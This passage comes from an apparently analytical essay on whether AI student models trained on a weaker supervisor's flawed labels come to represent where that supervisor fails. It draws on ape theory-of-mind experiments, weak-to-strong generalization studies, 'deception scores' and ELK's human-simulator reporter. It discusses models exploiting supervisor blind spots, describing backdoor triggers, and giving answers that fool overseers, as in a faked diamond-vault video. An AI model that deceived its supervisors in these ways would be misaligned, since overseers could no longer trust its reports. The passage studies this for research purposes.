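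The second variant was a competition. Eighteen chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes, and a person pulled the food away if she saw them reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a lid made of dark screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lid was open but not when it was closed, although the person still could. They chose the box with the opaque lid in about 56% of trials, or roughly 13 of 24, where guessing would give 12. In a control with an opaque and a transparent lid, they showed no preference when the person had left the room. They didn't improve with practice, which makes it less likely that they learned the right box through rewards. The effect is statistically significant (*P* = 0.036) but small.

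Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, tested 47 apes with videos. Each ape first learned at close range that a cloth barrier was opaque or translucent. It then watched an actor see an object go into one of two boxes. The actor hid behind a barrier that looked the same for both groups, and someone moved the object and then took it away. The actor came back and reached towards the space between the boxes. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there, while the others had no such bias (*P* = 0.033 for the difference). The groups did not clearly differ in which box they looked at first. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box, 13 in one group and 17 in the other.

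Results in other species are mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ravens passed a test with peepholes in 2016, but the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports a negative result.

Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005), argues that the goggles test fails by Povinelli and Vonk's own standards. An animal that has worn the dark bucket may have learned only that one cannot do much while wearing it. It can then beg from the person who can do things, without itself having any idea of seeing. Kano and colleagues concede that an ape might similarly have learned which barrier blocks a line of sight, and then applied a rule it already had about how individuals act when their line of sight is blocked. Povinelli wrote in 2020 that the challenges remained as vital as they had been twenty years earlier.

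The dispute is partly about whether the variable must have mental content, such as "he sees it", or whether the animal only has to treat cues that look quite different as signs of the same underlying condition. Andrews quotes Penn and Povinelli (2007), who accept evidence that meets the second, weaker standard as a genuine case of postulating such a variable. The transfer experiments give some support to this weaker claim, because the apes used what they had learned from one point of view to predict what would happen from another. They give much less support to any particular account of what the variable means. The same uncertainty applies to the students, where a state could mean "long" or "the supervisor will miss this".

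### Changing what the supervisor can check

A goggles test for students needs a fact that the student can learn from its own work and then apply to the supervisor. Suppose a student grades answers with two reading tools, K and M. K shows all of an answer, but M cuts off the text after the first page, so with M the student cannot tell whether a long answer is right. The student then reads that its supervisor has been using M and has now switched to K. The names are arbitrary, and the student has never seen a label that anyone produced with K.

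With K, the supervisor judges all hundred answers correctly, so twenty of its labels change. The table student still returns its stored labels, so it matches 80 of the new ones. The rule student also matches 80, because nothing connects its length test to the name of a tool. The two-part student matches all 100 only if information about the supervisor's tools can change its competence variable. If only the answers set that variable, the student also matches 80. Passing therefore requires a separate variable that responds to evidence about the supervisor.

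An easier test gives each student a little new training, in which the supervisor now rejects two of the wrong long answers, and checks what happens to the other eighteen. The table student changes only those two labels. The rule student may stop treating long answers differently, which corrects all twenty if it can check long answers, or it may store the two as exceptions. The same is true of the two-part student. Correcting the other eighteen therefore rules out a lookup table, but it does not distinguish the rule student from the two-part student.

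A third test trains each student to judge whether the supervisor's old label on an answer is right. The researcher uses a few examples of each kind for training and the rest for testing. The table student has no basis for judging answers outside the training examples. The rule student can classify labels on short answers as right, but it has not computed which long answers are right, so it scores 80 by always replying "right". The two-part student needs only one new link, from its competence variable to the new output, to score 100.

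| Test | Table student | Rule student | Two-part student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears that the supervisor has switched tools | 80 | 80 | 80, or 100 if the variable responds to the news |
| Sees two corrected labels | 82 | 82 to 100 | 82 to 100 |
| Judges whether old labels are right | Only the examples | 80 at first | 100 |

Scores are out of 100. The last row separates the students only if the rule student doesn't start checking long answers for the new purpose. If it can check them, a few more examples may be enough for it to catch up. The exception student may need hardly any examples, because it already represents both truth and length. The students differ in how many examples they need, so a researcher would have to set a threshold in advance.

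Whiten's count suggests a more demanding design, in which the student must predict the supervisor's label, decide which answers need a second reader, and estimate how often the supervisor will be right on a batch. All three tasks depend on the supervisor's competence. The student is then taught a new weakness of the supervisor, such as answers that contain tables, through the labels alone. A student with direct links has to learn the new cue separately for each task, so its predicted labels change but its choices about second readers do not. If one variable serves all three tasks, a single new link changes them all at once.

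Passing would be good evidence of a shared state, because the student has had no training on tables in the other two tasks. If it were guessing, it would get all twenty yes-or-no decisions right about once in a million attempts. The shared state could still represent something cruder than the supervisor's competence, such as a tendency to approve answers with tables. Representing that tendency would be enough for all three tasks, and it would mislead the student only if the supervisor began rejecting every answer with a table.

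Tests like these can also miss a representation that the network has. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, discuss how hard it is to infer a network's representations from its performance. A network may represent something and still fail the test because another part of it interferes, much as a young child may understand that a hidden toy still exists but not bother to look for it. They also describe a test meant to show whether animals grasp the relation "same or different", which some animals passed by responding to how varied the items were. Vegner and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need support from studies of the network's internal states, such as the interventions on the two-part student.

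### Stating a rule learned from examples

Researchers can ask a language model what it has learned, which they cannot do with an ape. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although none of the training examples contained its name. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a function could write down its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

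Betley, Bao and colleagues extended this to a model's own habits in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Models trained to pick the riskier of two gambles later described themselves as risk-seeking, though the training data contained no description of the habit. Models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. Some could also report that their behaviour depended on a hidden trigger, but by default they could not state the trigger.

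In both studies, training on one kind of output changed the answers to different kinds of questions, as the design with several uses requires. After training only on labels, such a student might be able to say that its supervisor approves long answers without checking them. But neither study included questions about a supervisor's mistakes. A student that reported "I accept long answers" would be describing its own habit, and would still have to recognize that habit as a weakness of the supervisor.

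Wang, Engels and colleagues offer a simple explanation for many such results in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They found that the training often amounts to adding the same vector to the model's internal states on every input, which pushes the model towards a general concept such as risk. This one change affects many outputs, so a shared state does exist. But a vector that is the same for every input cannot by itself distinguish the answers the supervisor judges correctly from those it misjudges. It could represent a constant fact, such as "long answers get approved", while the rest of the network worked out which answers are long and which are wrong.

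Goodale and Mascarenhas give a reason not to expect transfer by default. They re-examined a network that other researchers had trained on many small artificial languages, in which some words stand for colored discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network had seemed to combine words as systematically as people do, but it struggled to learn rules even slightly outside its training range and made unsystematic errors on many problems inside that range. Similarly, a student might generalise correctly about its supervisor across a thousand long answers and still fail when the supervisor's weakness takes a form the labels never covered.

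## What students trained on flawed labels have been seen to do

Most experiments on students with flawed supervisors measure the student's accuracy, its confidence and how often it agrees with its supervisor. Researchers have seldom looked inside such a student for a variable that represents the supervisor's competence. The experiments therefore give direct evidence about how students fit a supervisor's labels, but only indirect evidence about whether they model the supervisor.

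Burns and colleagues ran the best-known experiments in 2023 with language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They used 22 language tasks converted into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. They scored each student by how much it recovered of the performance gap between its supervisor and the same student model trained on correct labels. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess, recovery was near zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On preferences, recovery was usually about 10%.

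### Repeating the supervisor's errors

A student that copies nothing may still recover little of the gap because it learned the task badly. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, the fraction of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

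On yes-or-no questions, one can work out how many. If *W* is the supervisor's accuracy, *S* the student's and *A* their agreement, the share of items that both get wrong is

(*A* + 1 − *W* − *S*) / 2

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 75% accurate and they agree on 85% of items. Both are then wrong on 20% of items, so the student repeats two thirds of the supervisor's mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 7.5%. On such questions, whenever agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, more than half of the student's mistakes are also the supervisor's.

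Some items are hard for any model, so a student can make the same mistakes as its supervisor without copying them. The course of training is better evidence of copying, because the students first got better at the task and then learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. The language tasks showed a similar pattern, and stopping at the best moment, which requires the true answers, raised recovery on them by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training.

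Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate and the training rewarded imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

Under the encoding criterion, small students oddly rank above more capable ones, because they repeat more of the supervisor's mistakes. A reader who has the true answers can therefore recover more of the supervisor's competence map from a small student. If a very capable student answers everything correctly, its answers reveal nothing about this particular supervisor, whatever information the student holds about it. The separate-variable criterion would not count such unused information either, because it requires the variable to affect the output.

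Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to also reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. For the largest students, the student's own rounded prediction made up as much as 75% of the training target, and the supervisor's label made up the rest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student agreed with the supervisor less often than it was correct, which means it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

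The added reward gives the student's own view the same weight on every item in a batch, whether the supervisor's label is right or wrong, so it contains no information about where the supervisor fails. A student can therefore avoid many of its supervisor's mistakes without representing which labels are wrong, as long as it has a fairly good idea of the right answers.

Burns and colleagues also studied what these students represent, by training linear classifiers to read the true answer from a model's final internal states. On a subset of the language tasks, the classifiers' accuracy rose from 72% on the original model to 78% after the model was trained on the weak supervisor's labels. Training the whole model on true answers gave 82%. So training on flawed labels made the truth easier to read, whereas in Tsiokos's small networks the quantities that the prediction didn't need became harder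 to read. The difference may be that a mostly correct supervisor's labels depend heavily on the truth. The result fits the exception student, which represents the truth and learns where to depart from it. But the classifiers were trained to read the true answer, not whether the supervisor's label was right.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes they could control. They represented each of a set of science questions as a fixed list of numbers, taken from the internal states of a mid-sized model. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only the first *k* numbers in the list. A student with access to more numbers could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra ones a weight of zero.

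| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Perfectly imitable | Little improvement on the supervisor, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random flips at the same rate | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| Imitable errors with random flips added | Accuracy close to the supervisor's before the flips |

The student trained on labels with mixed errors filtered out the random flips and kept the systematic mistakes. It is one weighted sum followed by a threshold, and no part of it represents the supervisor's competence. The frozen numbers could not contain anything specific to this supervisor either, because the researchers computed them before it existed. The student therefore meets the encoding criterion to the extent that it reproduces the supervisor, but it fails the separate-variable criterion.

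In another experiment, researchers started from the true labels of each language dataset and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. They flipped random items, the longest items, the items on which a strong model trained on true answers was least confident, or the items that model most confidently got right. How much performance the students recovered varied widely, even though all the sets of labels were equally accurate. Students trained with random flips often kept improving throughout training. Those trained by a real weak supervisor often improved and then overfitted, and those trained with flips on the longest items overfitted much faster.

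Li and Cai give a theoretical example of the same effect. In two situations, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

The flips on the longest items come closest to requiring a competence variable. A supervisor whose labels are reversed on long items is harder to copy than the hundred-answer supervisor, which accepts every long item, because the student has to give the wrong answer reliably on new items, and for that it needs information about the right one. The natural solution is to work out the truth and reverse it when the item is long. The two-part student works the same way but uses competence instead of length, and with these labels the two coincide on every item.

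Even so, a student might learn different cues for long items, with no shared state that reverses the answer. Changing the student's internal representation of length would help show which is true. If one change corrected all the long items at once, the student would have a single state that functions as a competence variable, although that state could still represent only "long". Burns and colleagues measured the student's accuracy and its agreement with the labels, which cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

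### A label the student can read

In the most extreme of these experiments, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by including the weak supervisor's label in the prompt. Every prompt ended with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", with "correct" or "incorrect" matching the label. They then trained the student on the same labels as before.

The students became almost perfect copies of their supervisors, with an average recovery across tasks of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a recovery of 0.2 puts the student at 74%, and 0.002 puts it at 70.04%. With the added reward for confidence, average recovery was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although some tasks still showed real improvement.

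The student can do this task without knowing where its supervisor fails. It can ignore the question and repeat the word "correct" or "incorrect" that appears near the end of the prompt. In the hundred-answer example, such a student would match all 100 labels, including the 20 wrong ones, without checking any answer's length or correctness.

Whether this student meets the encoding criterion depends on how the criterion is read. A reader with the student's outputs and the true answers can recover the supervisor's whole competence map, so the student seems to meet it. But the student only repeats the label stated in the prompt, and it would compute the same function for any supervisor, however accurate. All the information about this supervisor comes from the prompts. To use the student to find out how the supervisor would judge a new answer, an auditor would first have to get the supervisor's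 judgment and put it in the prompt.

A defender of the encoding criterion should therefore require that the inputs not contain the supervisor's labels. The label-copying student would then fail, while the rule student would still pass. The separate-variable criterion already excludes the copying student. That student has an internal state for the stated label, but the state is easy to read from the input, so it fails the condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call "learned".

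The experiment also shows that one can conclude little from low recovery. A student that has learned the supervisor's systematic mistakes and a student that copies a label shown in its input can both score close to zero. A researcher could distinguish them by attaching a label the supervisor would never give, which the copying student should repeat but the other might not.

Burns and colleagues ran this test because they feared their other results were too optimistic. Their students had not been explicitly taught to imitate smaller models in pretraining, only in the later training on weak labels. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text, so they may find human errors much easier to imitate. Today's results with weak supervision may therefore overstate how well future models will perform under human supervision.

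The prompt experiment supports this worry as far as accuracy goes, because recovery almost disappeared once imitation became easy. It is weaker evidence about what a future student would represent. A model that predicts a person's mistakes without seeing the person's answer likely relies on knowledge of what people tend to believe. The prompt removes the need for such knowledge.

### Errors that reappear on new inputs

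An image experiment in *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) shows how closely a network can reproduce a pattern of mistakes that nobody has pointed out to it. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with each picture labeled only "animal" or "object". Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled each cat in the training data as an object with a probability of 30%, which made about 3% of all labels wrong. They then trained an image network until it fitted every training label.

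The network labeled roughly 30% of the cats in new pictures as objects and was largely unaffected on other animals, even though the training data never identified any picture as a cat. When Nakkiran and Bansal varied the rate of mislabeling on one category, the network mislabeled new pictures in that category at close to the same rate. They also tried a random pattern of errors in which each of the ten categories kept its label half the time and otherwise received one of two wrong labels, with probabilities of 20% and 30%. The network's errors on new pictures had almost the same pattern.

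The network makes errors on the same kind of picture as the labeler, and at the same rate, but it does not reproduce the labeler's individual mistakes. If the labeler also mislabeled a random 30% of the new cats, the two would agree on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. A network that called every cat an animal would agree with the labeler on 70%. An auditor could therefore learn from this network that the labeler has trouble with cats, but not which cats the labeler would get wrong.

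The effect does not appear in a simpler network that cannot tell cats from dogs, or in the image network if training stops early. This may explain why random errors did so little harm in Burns and colleagues' linear experiments, since those students had probably not fitted each label. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that early stopping is also one of the rival explanations for why students outperform their supervisors, along with greater capacity and heavier regularisation.

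Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that if a classifier fits its training labels exactly, its predictions on new items will match the proportions of labels within any category it could learn to recognise. They prove this, under mild assumptions, for the one-nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new item the label of the most similar item in the training data. This method has no learned internal state, and so no variable for the supervisor's competence.

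Such a classifier is the table student with a measure of similarity added. If the measure is suitable, the classifier can match a new long answer with a stored long one and accept it, as the supervisor would, without having extracted any rule about length. The regularity is in the stored labels and the measure of similarity. This weakens one defence of the encoding criterion, which is that a table student gives no label for the 101st answer, so a student that predicts the supervisor's label there must have found some regularity.

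### Learning the supervisor's style along with its mistakes

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, designed a task in which a student should learn its supervisor's style but not the supervisor's factual errors. The supervisors, small language models, answered questions in the voice of a pirate, and the student, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4o-mini, trained on their answers. In one answer, a small model adopted the voice but named John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman.

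Another model, GPT-4o, graded the students' answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Students trained directly on the weak answers picked up the style, but their content scores fell well below their level before training, and fell further when the supervisors were worse. In a second task, mathematical word problems, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak answers often made it less accurate.

Somerstep and colleagues also prove a limit on direct training in a simplified regression model. Let ε_w be the supervisor's bias, ε_0 the bias of the strong model before training, and η the strength of the pull towards the strong model's original state. The student's expected error is at least

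(1/(1 + η))² ε_w² + (η/(1 + η))² ε_0²

plus a further term that is never negative. At η = 0 the student inherits the supervisor's whole squared bias, and at η = 1 it keeps at least a quarter of each. Changing η moves the student between two flawed models but cannot remove both flaws.

They conclude that the student learns to "emulate the mistakes of the weak model". The scores support only the claim that students of less accurate supervisors give less accurate answers, not that a student errs on the same questions as its supervisor. For example, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", a trained GPT-3.5 said in a pirate's voice that it would help but gave no rhymes, although it had listed several before training. It seems to have learned to answer carelessly in general, which it could do without knowing what the supervisor gets wrong.

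Their remedy gives the strong model a few of the weak answers as examples in its prompt, asks it to write new answers, and then trains it on those. When Llama 2 7B supervised GPT-4o-mini, the average scores on a set of 100 questions about common misconceptions were:

| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Training through an intermediate model | 3.79 | 8.42 |
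| A stand-in for Burns and colleagues' reward for confidence | 7.92 | 2.38 |

In Somerstep and colleagues' theory, the remedy for flawed labels works because the strong model infers from the examples which of several possible behaviours the supervisor is demonstrating. But the strong model treats the examples as correct and has no variable for the chance that the supervisor is unreliable. So a student can infer what its supervisor wants, and largely avoid the supervisor's errors, without representing how competent the supervisor is.

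Somerstep and colleagues also object to Burns and colleagues' comparison of the student with its supervisor, because a student can beat its supervisor while doing worse than it did before training. On some chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues' students did worse than the same models with no training on the task.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that much of the damage comes from a supervisor's least certain answers. They had a small model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers were consistent enough. The percentage of the performance gap that the student recovered rose in all four settings:

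| Student and benchmark | All labels | Consistent labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K (school-level problems) | 7% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH (harder problems) | 36% | 113% |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 51% | 83% |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 66% | 120% |

A figure above 100% means the student beat the model trained on true answers. The gaps can be small. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%. Strict filtering also discards hard questions. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and beyond a certain point the students got worse.

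The filter estimates the supervisor's competence from outside the student, which receives only the surviving labels. The student's improvement shows that the discarded labels had been holding it back, but gives no reason to think that it ever represented which of them were wrong. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data with systematic biases, and uses the student itself to select examples. After ordinary training, it retrains the student on the examples about which the student is most confident. This selection relies on the student's confidence in its own answers, not on a judgment about the supervisor.

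### The deception score

Yang and colleagues make the most direct claim that a student perceives its supervisor's limits. In their harmlessness experiments, they split 12,000 pairs of answers equally between training on true labels, training on weak labels, and testing. They used models ranging from GPT-2, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, to Mistral-7B, and did additional runs on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion.

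They trained each student under three conditions. With no conflict, the student learned only from the weak labels. With an explicit conflict, training also pushed it further towards the harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. With an implicit conflict, it also learned from 4,000 accurately labeled examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

A *lost case* is a test item that the student gets right without the conflict and wrong with it. The deception score is

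(lost cases that the strong model knows and the weak model does not) / (all lost cases)

As before, a model "knows" a case if it has at least 0.75 confidence in the right answer. Deception scores in the first set of experiments were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened. The pattern held at confidence thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, although each result comes from a single training run.

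The formula uses the true answers and the outputs of four models: the supervisor, a copy of the strong model trained on true labels, and the student with and without the conflict. It does not measure anything inside the student or use any answer the student gives about its supervisor. The phrase "the strong model knows" refers to the copy trained on true labels, not the student whose errors are counted.

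If the conflict caused losses at random, the score would equal the share of cases known only to the strong model among those the student originally got right. A student could therefore get a positive score without modeling its supervisor. Yang and colleagues partly address this by showing that, with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the score grew faster across students than the test set's share of cases known only to the strong model. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

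But losses need not be random for a student to lack a model of its supervisor. Suppose a student has learned to match its supervisor's confidence exactly, and the conflict lowers its confidence in the harmless answer by 0.10 on every one of 100 test items:

| Items | Supervisor's confidence | Student before and after | Strong copy's confidence | Lost? | Counts as deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
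| 60 | 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.95 | No | No |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.60 | No (wrong before) | No |

The score is 12/20 = 0.6, as high as the highest range Yang and colleagues mention, even though this student treats every item the same way. Its losses fall where the supervisor is unsure because it inherited the supervisor's uncertainty on those items, and a small push can change its answer.

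Yang and colleagues' own example, a request for ways to steal electricity, fits this account. The supervisor's confidence in the harmless answer was 0.43, and the strong copy's was 0.99. The student's was 0.53 without the conflict, barely favoring the harmless answer, and 0.30 with it. In the explicit-conflict condition, the additional push applies only to items where the student already favors the wrong answer, and the supervisor's labels were probably poor on those items.

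In the first experiments, the students trained on the supervisor's probabilities, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this let them identify the limits of its knowledge. Such a student's outputs do encode the supervisor's uncertainty, which a plain "accept" or "reject" would hide. However, the scores were similar when students received only the supervisor's choice between two answers. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that correct and incorrect choices alone may reveal what the supervisor knows. A student's predictions could also become uncertain wherever the choices follow no pattern it can learn, without the student attributing this to the supervisor.

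Yang and colleagues concede that wrong labels might also explain the errors in the no-conflict condition. There they compared the student with the strong copy trained on true labels, and many of the student's additional errors fell on cases known only to the strong model, where the weak labels are more often wrong. They consider the conflict experiments cleaner because those compare two students trained on the same weak labels. That comparison controls for errors that both students make, but not for the greater fragility of answers learned from poor labels.

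Yang and colleagues tried to reduce deception by removing every label on which the supervisor had less than 0.75 confidence in the right answer, so the student saw only correct, confident labels. The deception scores did not fall substantially, which is the best evidence against an explanation based only on wrong labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student might infer its supervisor's weak areas from which kinds of example are missing. A simpler possibility is that the student learned less about harmlessness in the areas where it saw few examples, so its answers there were easier to overturn. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

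Training through a model of intermediate ability lowered the scores. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate model knowing some cases that the weak one doesn't, which leaves the student fewer in which to deceive. But a better supervisor also gives better labels, which would make the student's answers firmer to begin with. To separate these two effects, a researcher could keep the training labels fixed and change only what the student reads about who will check its work.

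### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), tries to distinguish errors that a student inherits from errors it makes where its supervisor gives no clear guidance. It calls the second kind "blind-spot deception". For a chosen margin τ, it measures the share of the student's errors in which the student's confidence in the right answer is below 0.5 − τ while the supervisor's is within τ of 0.5. Cases where both models are confidently wrong don't count as blind-spot deception.

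The measure needs no conflicting objective and no copy of the strong model trained on true labels, but its result can depend heavily on τ. In the electricity example, it would count the student's error at τ = 0.10, because the student's 0.30 is below 0.40 and the supervisor's 0.43 is within 0.10 of 0.5. It would not count the error at τ = 0.05, because the supervisor is too far from 0.5, or at τ = 0.25, because the student is not confident enough.

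Osooli and colleagues tested four ways of training the weak and strong models, with and without reinforcement learning, on two public datasets of human preferences. The variance of the student's scores was more strongly associated with blind-spot deception than the other quantities they compared. The covariance between student and supervisor added less information. They propose using the student's variance as an early warning.

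Part of that association may be built into the measure. A student whose scores vary widely has more scores far from 0.5, so its errors are more likely to be confident ones. One might expect a student that tracked its supervisor's doubts closely to show a strong statistical dependence on the supervisor, but Osooli and colleagues found that this dependence does not by itself explain the failures. Their score separates confident errors the student shares with the supervisor from confident errors it makes where the supervisor is unsure. Like Yang and colleagues' score, it uses only the true answers and the models' confidence, so a student that was just overconfident on hard cases would score as highly as one that had learned where its supervisor could not judge.

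## Predicting the human's answer: the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to report facts that it knows but its supervisors cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, describes a student that seems to contain a model of its supervisor by construction.

In their story, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the *predictor* takes the current camera footage and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a robber take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must somehow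 have accounted for the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables in which the probability of each depends on the values of some of the others. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack".

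The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* takes only the video and actions from the predictor, works out what a human who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

| What happened | Direct translator: "still in the room?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
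| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows and none from the human's blind spot, shown in the bottom row. Both reporters therefore fit the data perfectly, and the answers give the training process no basis for preferring one over the other.

Any mistake in the training answers would favor the simulator, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside because they think there are plausible ways to get the error rate low enough, and that the direct translator is hard to learn even from perfect answers. The problem is worse in the hundred-answer example, where a student that reported the truth would match 80 of the supervisor's labels and one that simulated the supervisor would match all 100.

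### A model of the human's world

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews the 197 proposals that the center received in an early 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to the review, the simulator's method suggests that the simulator contains a description of "the human's model". This phrase means the human's model of the world, with variables for diamonds, robbers and cameras. The story gives the simulator no variable for the human, or for whether the human is right.

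To represent the human's competence, the simulator would have to compare the human's conclusion with the truth, which it never works out. In this respect it resembles the rule student, which accepts long answers without checking them, though the simulator has copied a whole way of reasoning from its supervisor instead of one test for length. The predictor next to it does represent the theft, so the network as a whole represents both the truth and the human's verdict, but the simulator's answers don't depend on comparing them.

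*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* goes further and argues that the simulator need not predict the human at all. Suppose we train a system on questions and correct answers that humans worked out. It could learn to reason as humans do. Learning to predict what a human would say would take the same reasoning plus an extra step, and the system has no obvious reason to add it. On this view, a reporter is a simulator because it reasons for itself and ignores what the predictor has worked out, not because it is trying to look good to people. Other reporters could reason for themselves in less human ways, answer every question that humans can answer, and still fail on harder ones because they lack the ability.

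The post adds that the extra step becomes more likely as more human bias shows up in the training answers. That is plausible, but flawed answers don't require the step either. A reporter that reasons the way people do will make their mistakes without representing them as anyone's mistakes.

### What the argument needs

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an *evaluation simulator* as any agent whose answer is the evaluator's best guess about the truth. The evaluator need not be human, and the definition does not specify how the agent arrives at its answer.

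They say an evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. The hundred-answer supervisor makes such mistakes. Given a long wrong answer, an agent that can check it would guess that the answer is wrong and that the supervisor will accept it. A supervisor that flipped a random 20% of its labels would not make learnable mistakes, because its most likely verdict on each answer would still be the correct one.

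By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent (one that answers optimally, as measured by the training reward) is an evaluation simulator. The agent earns a reward only when its answer matches the evaluator's, so its best answer is the verdict it considers most likely. Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators that are perfect in training but fail elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator. The theorem establishes this risk but doesn't measure it.

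None of this requires a separate model of the evaluator. All three students trained on the hundred labels answer as evaluation simulators on those items. The theorem's conclusion that the agent is dishonest does depend on internal beliefs, since an agent is dishonest only if it believes something other than what it answers. For this part, Friedl and colleagues use a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt. It implies that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. The evaluator is part of that environment, so such an agent would also have learned how the evaluator reaches its verdicts.

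I think this is the best available argument that good answers imply a model of the supervisor, but its condition is very demanding. The agent must also adapt perfectly when, for example, the evaluator gets a better instrument or loses one, which a student trained on a fixed set of labels has never had to do. The theorem concerns what an agent's choices reveal across all those changes, so it supports the encoding criterion more directly than the separate-variable criterion.

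The original argument also depends only on the reporter's input-output function. Any reporter that gives the human's answers will miss the hidden theft, however it computes them. The explicit model shows that such a reporter can exist and puts an upper limit on the computation it needs. Simulating the human takes an amount of computation that depends on the size of the human's Bayes net, while translating depends on the size of the predictor's, which could be far larger. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room may take a complicated translation. A shortcut that gave the human's answers without the human's reasoning would take even less computation than simulating the human, which would make the problem worse.

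The explicit model also lets us predict a specific answer in new cases. A reporter that reasons like a human will answer "yes" when the theft is hidden. A reporter that merely agreed with humans on the training set might say anything, because many functions fit the easy questions and most of them are neither honest nor human-like.

### Looking for the human inside the reporter

Theorem 5.2 applies to training methods that cannot distinguish between equally capable agents. It might not apply to a method that examines how the reporter computes its answers, and several contest entries tried such methods.

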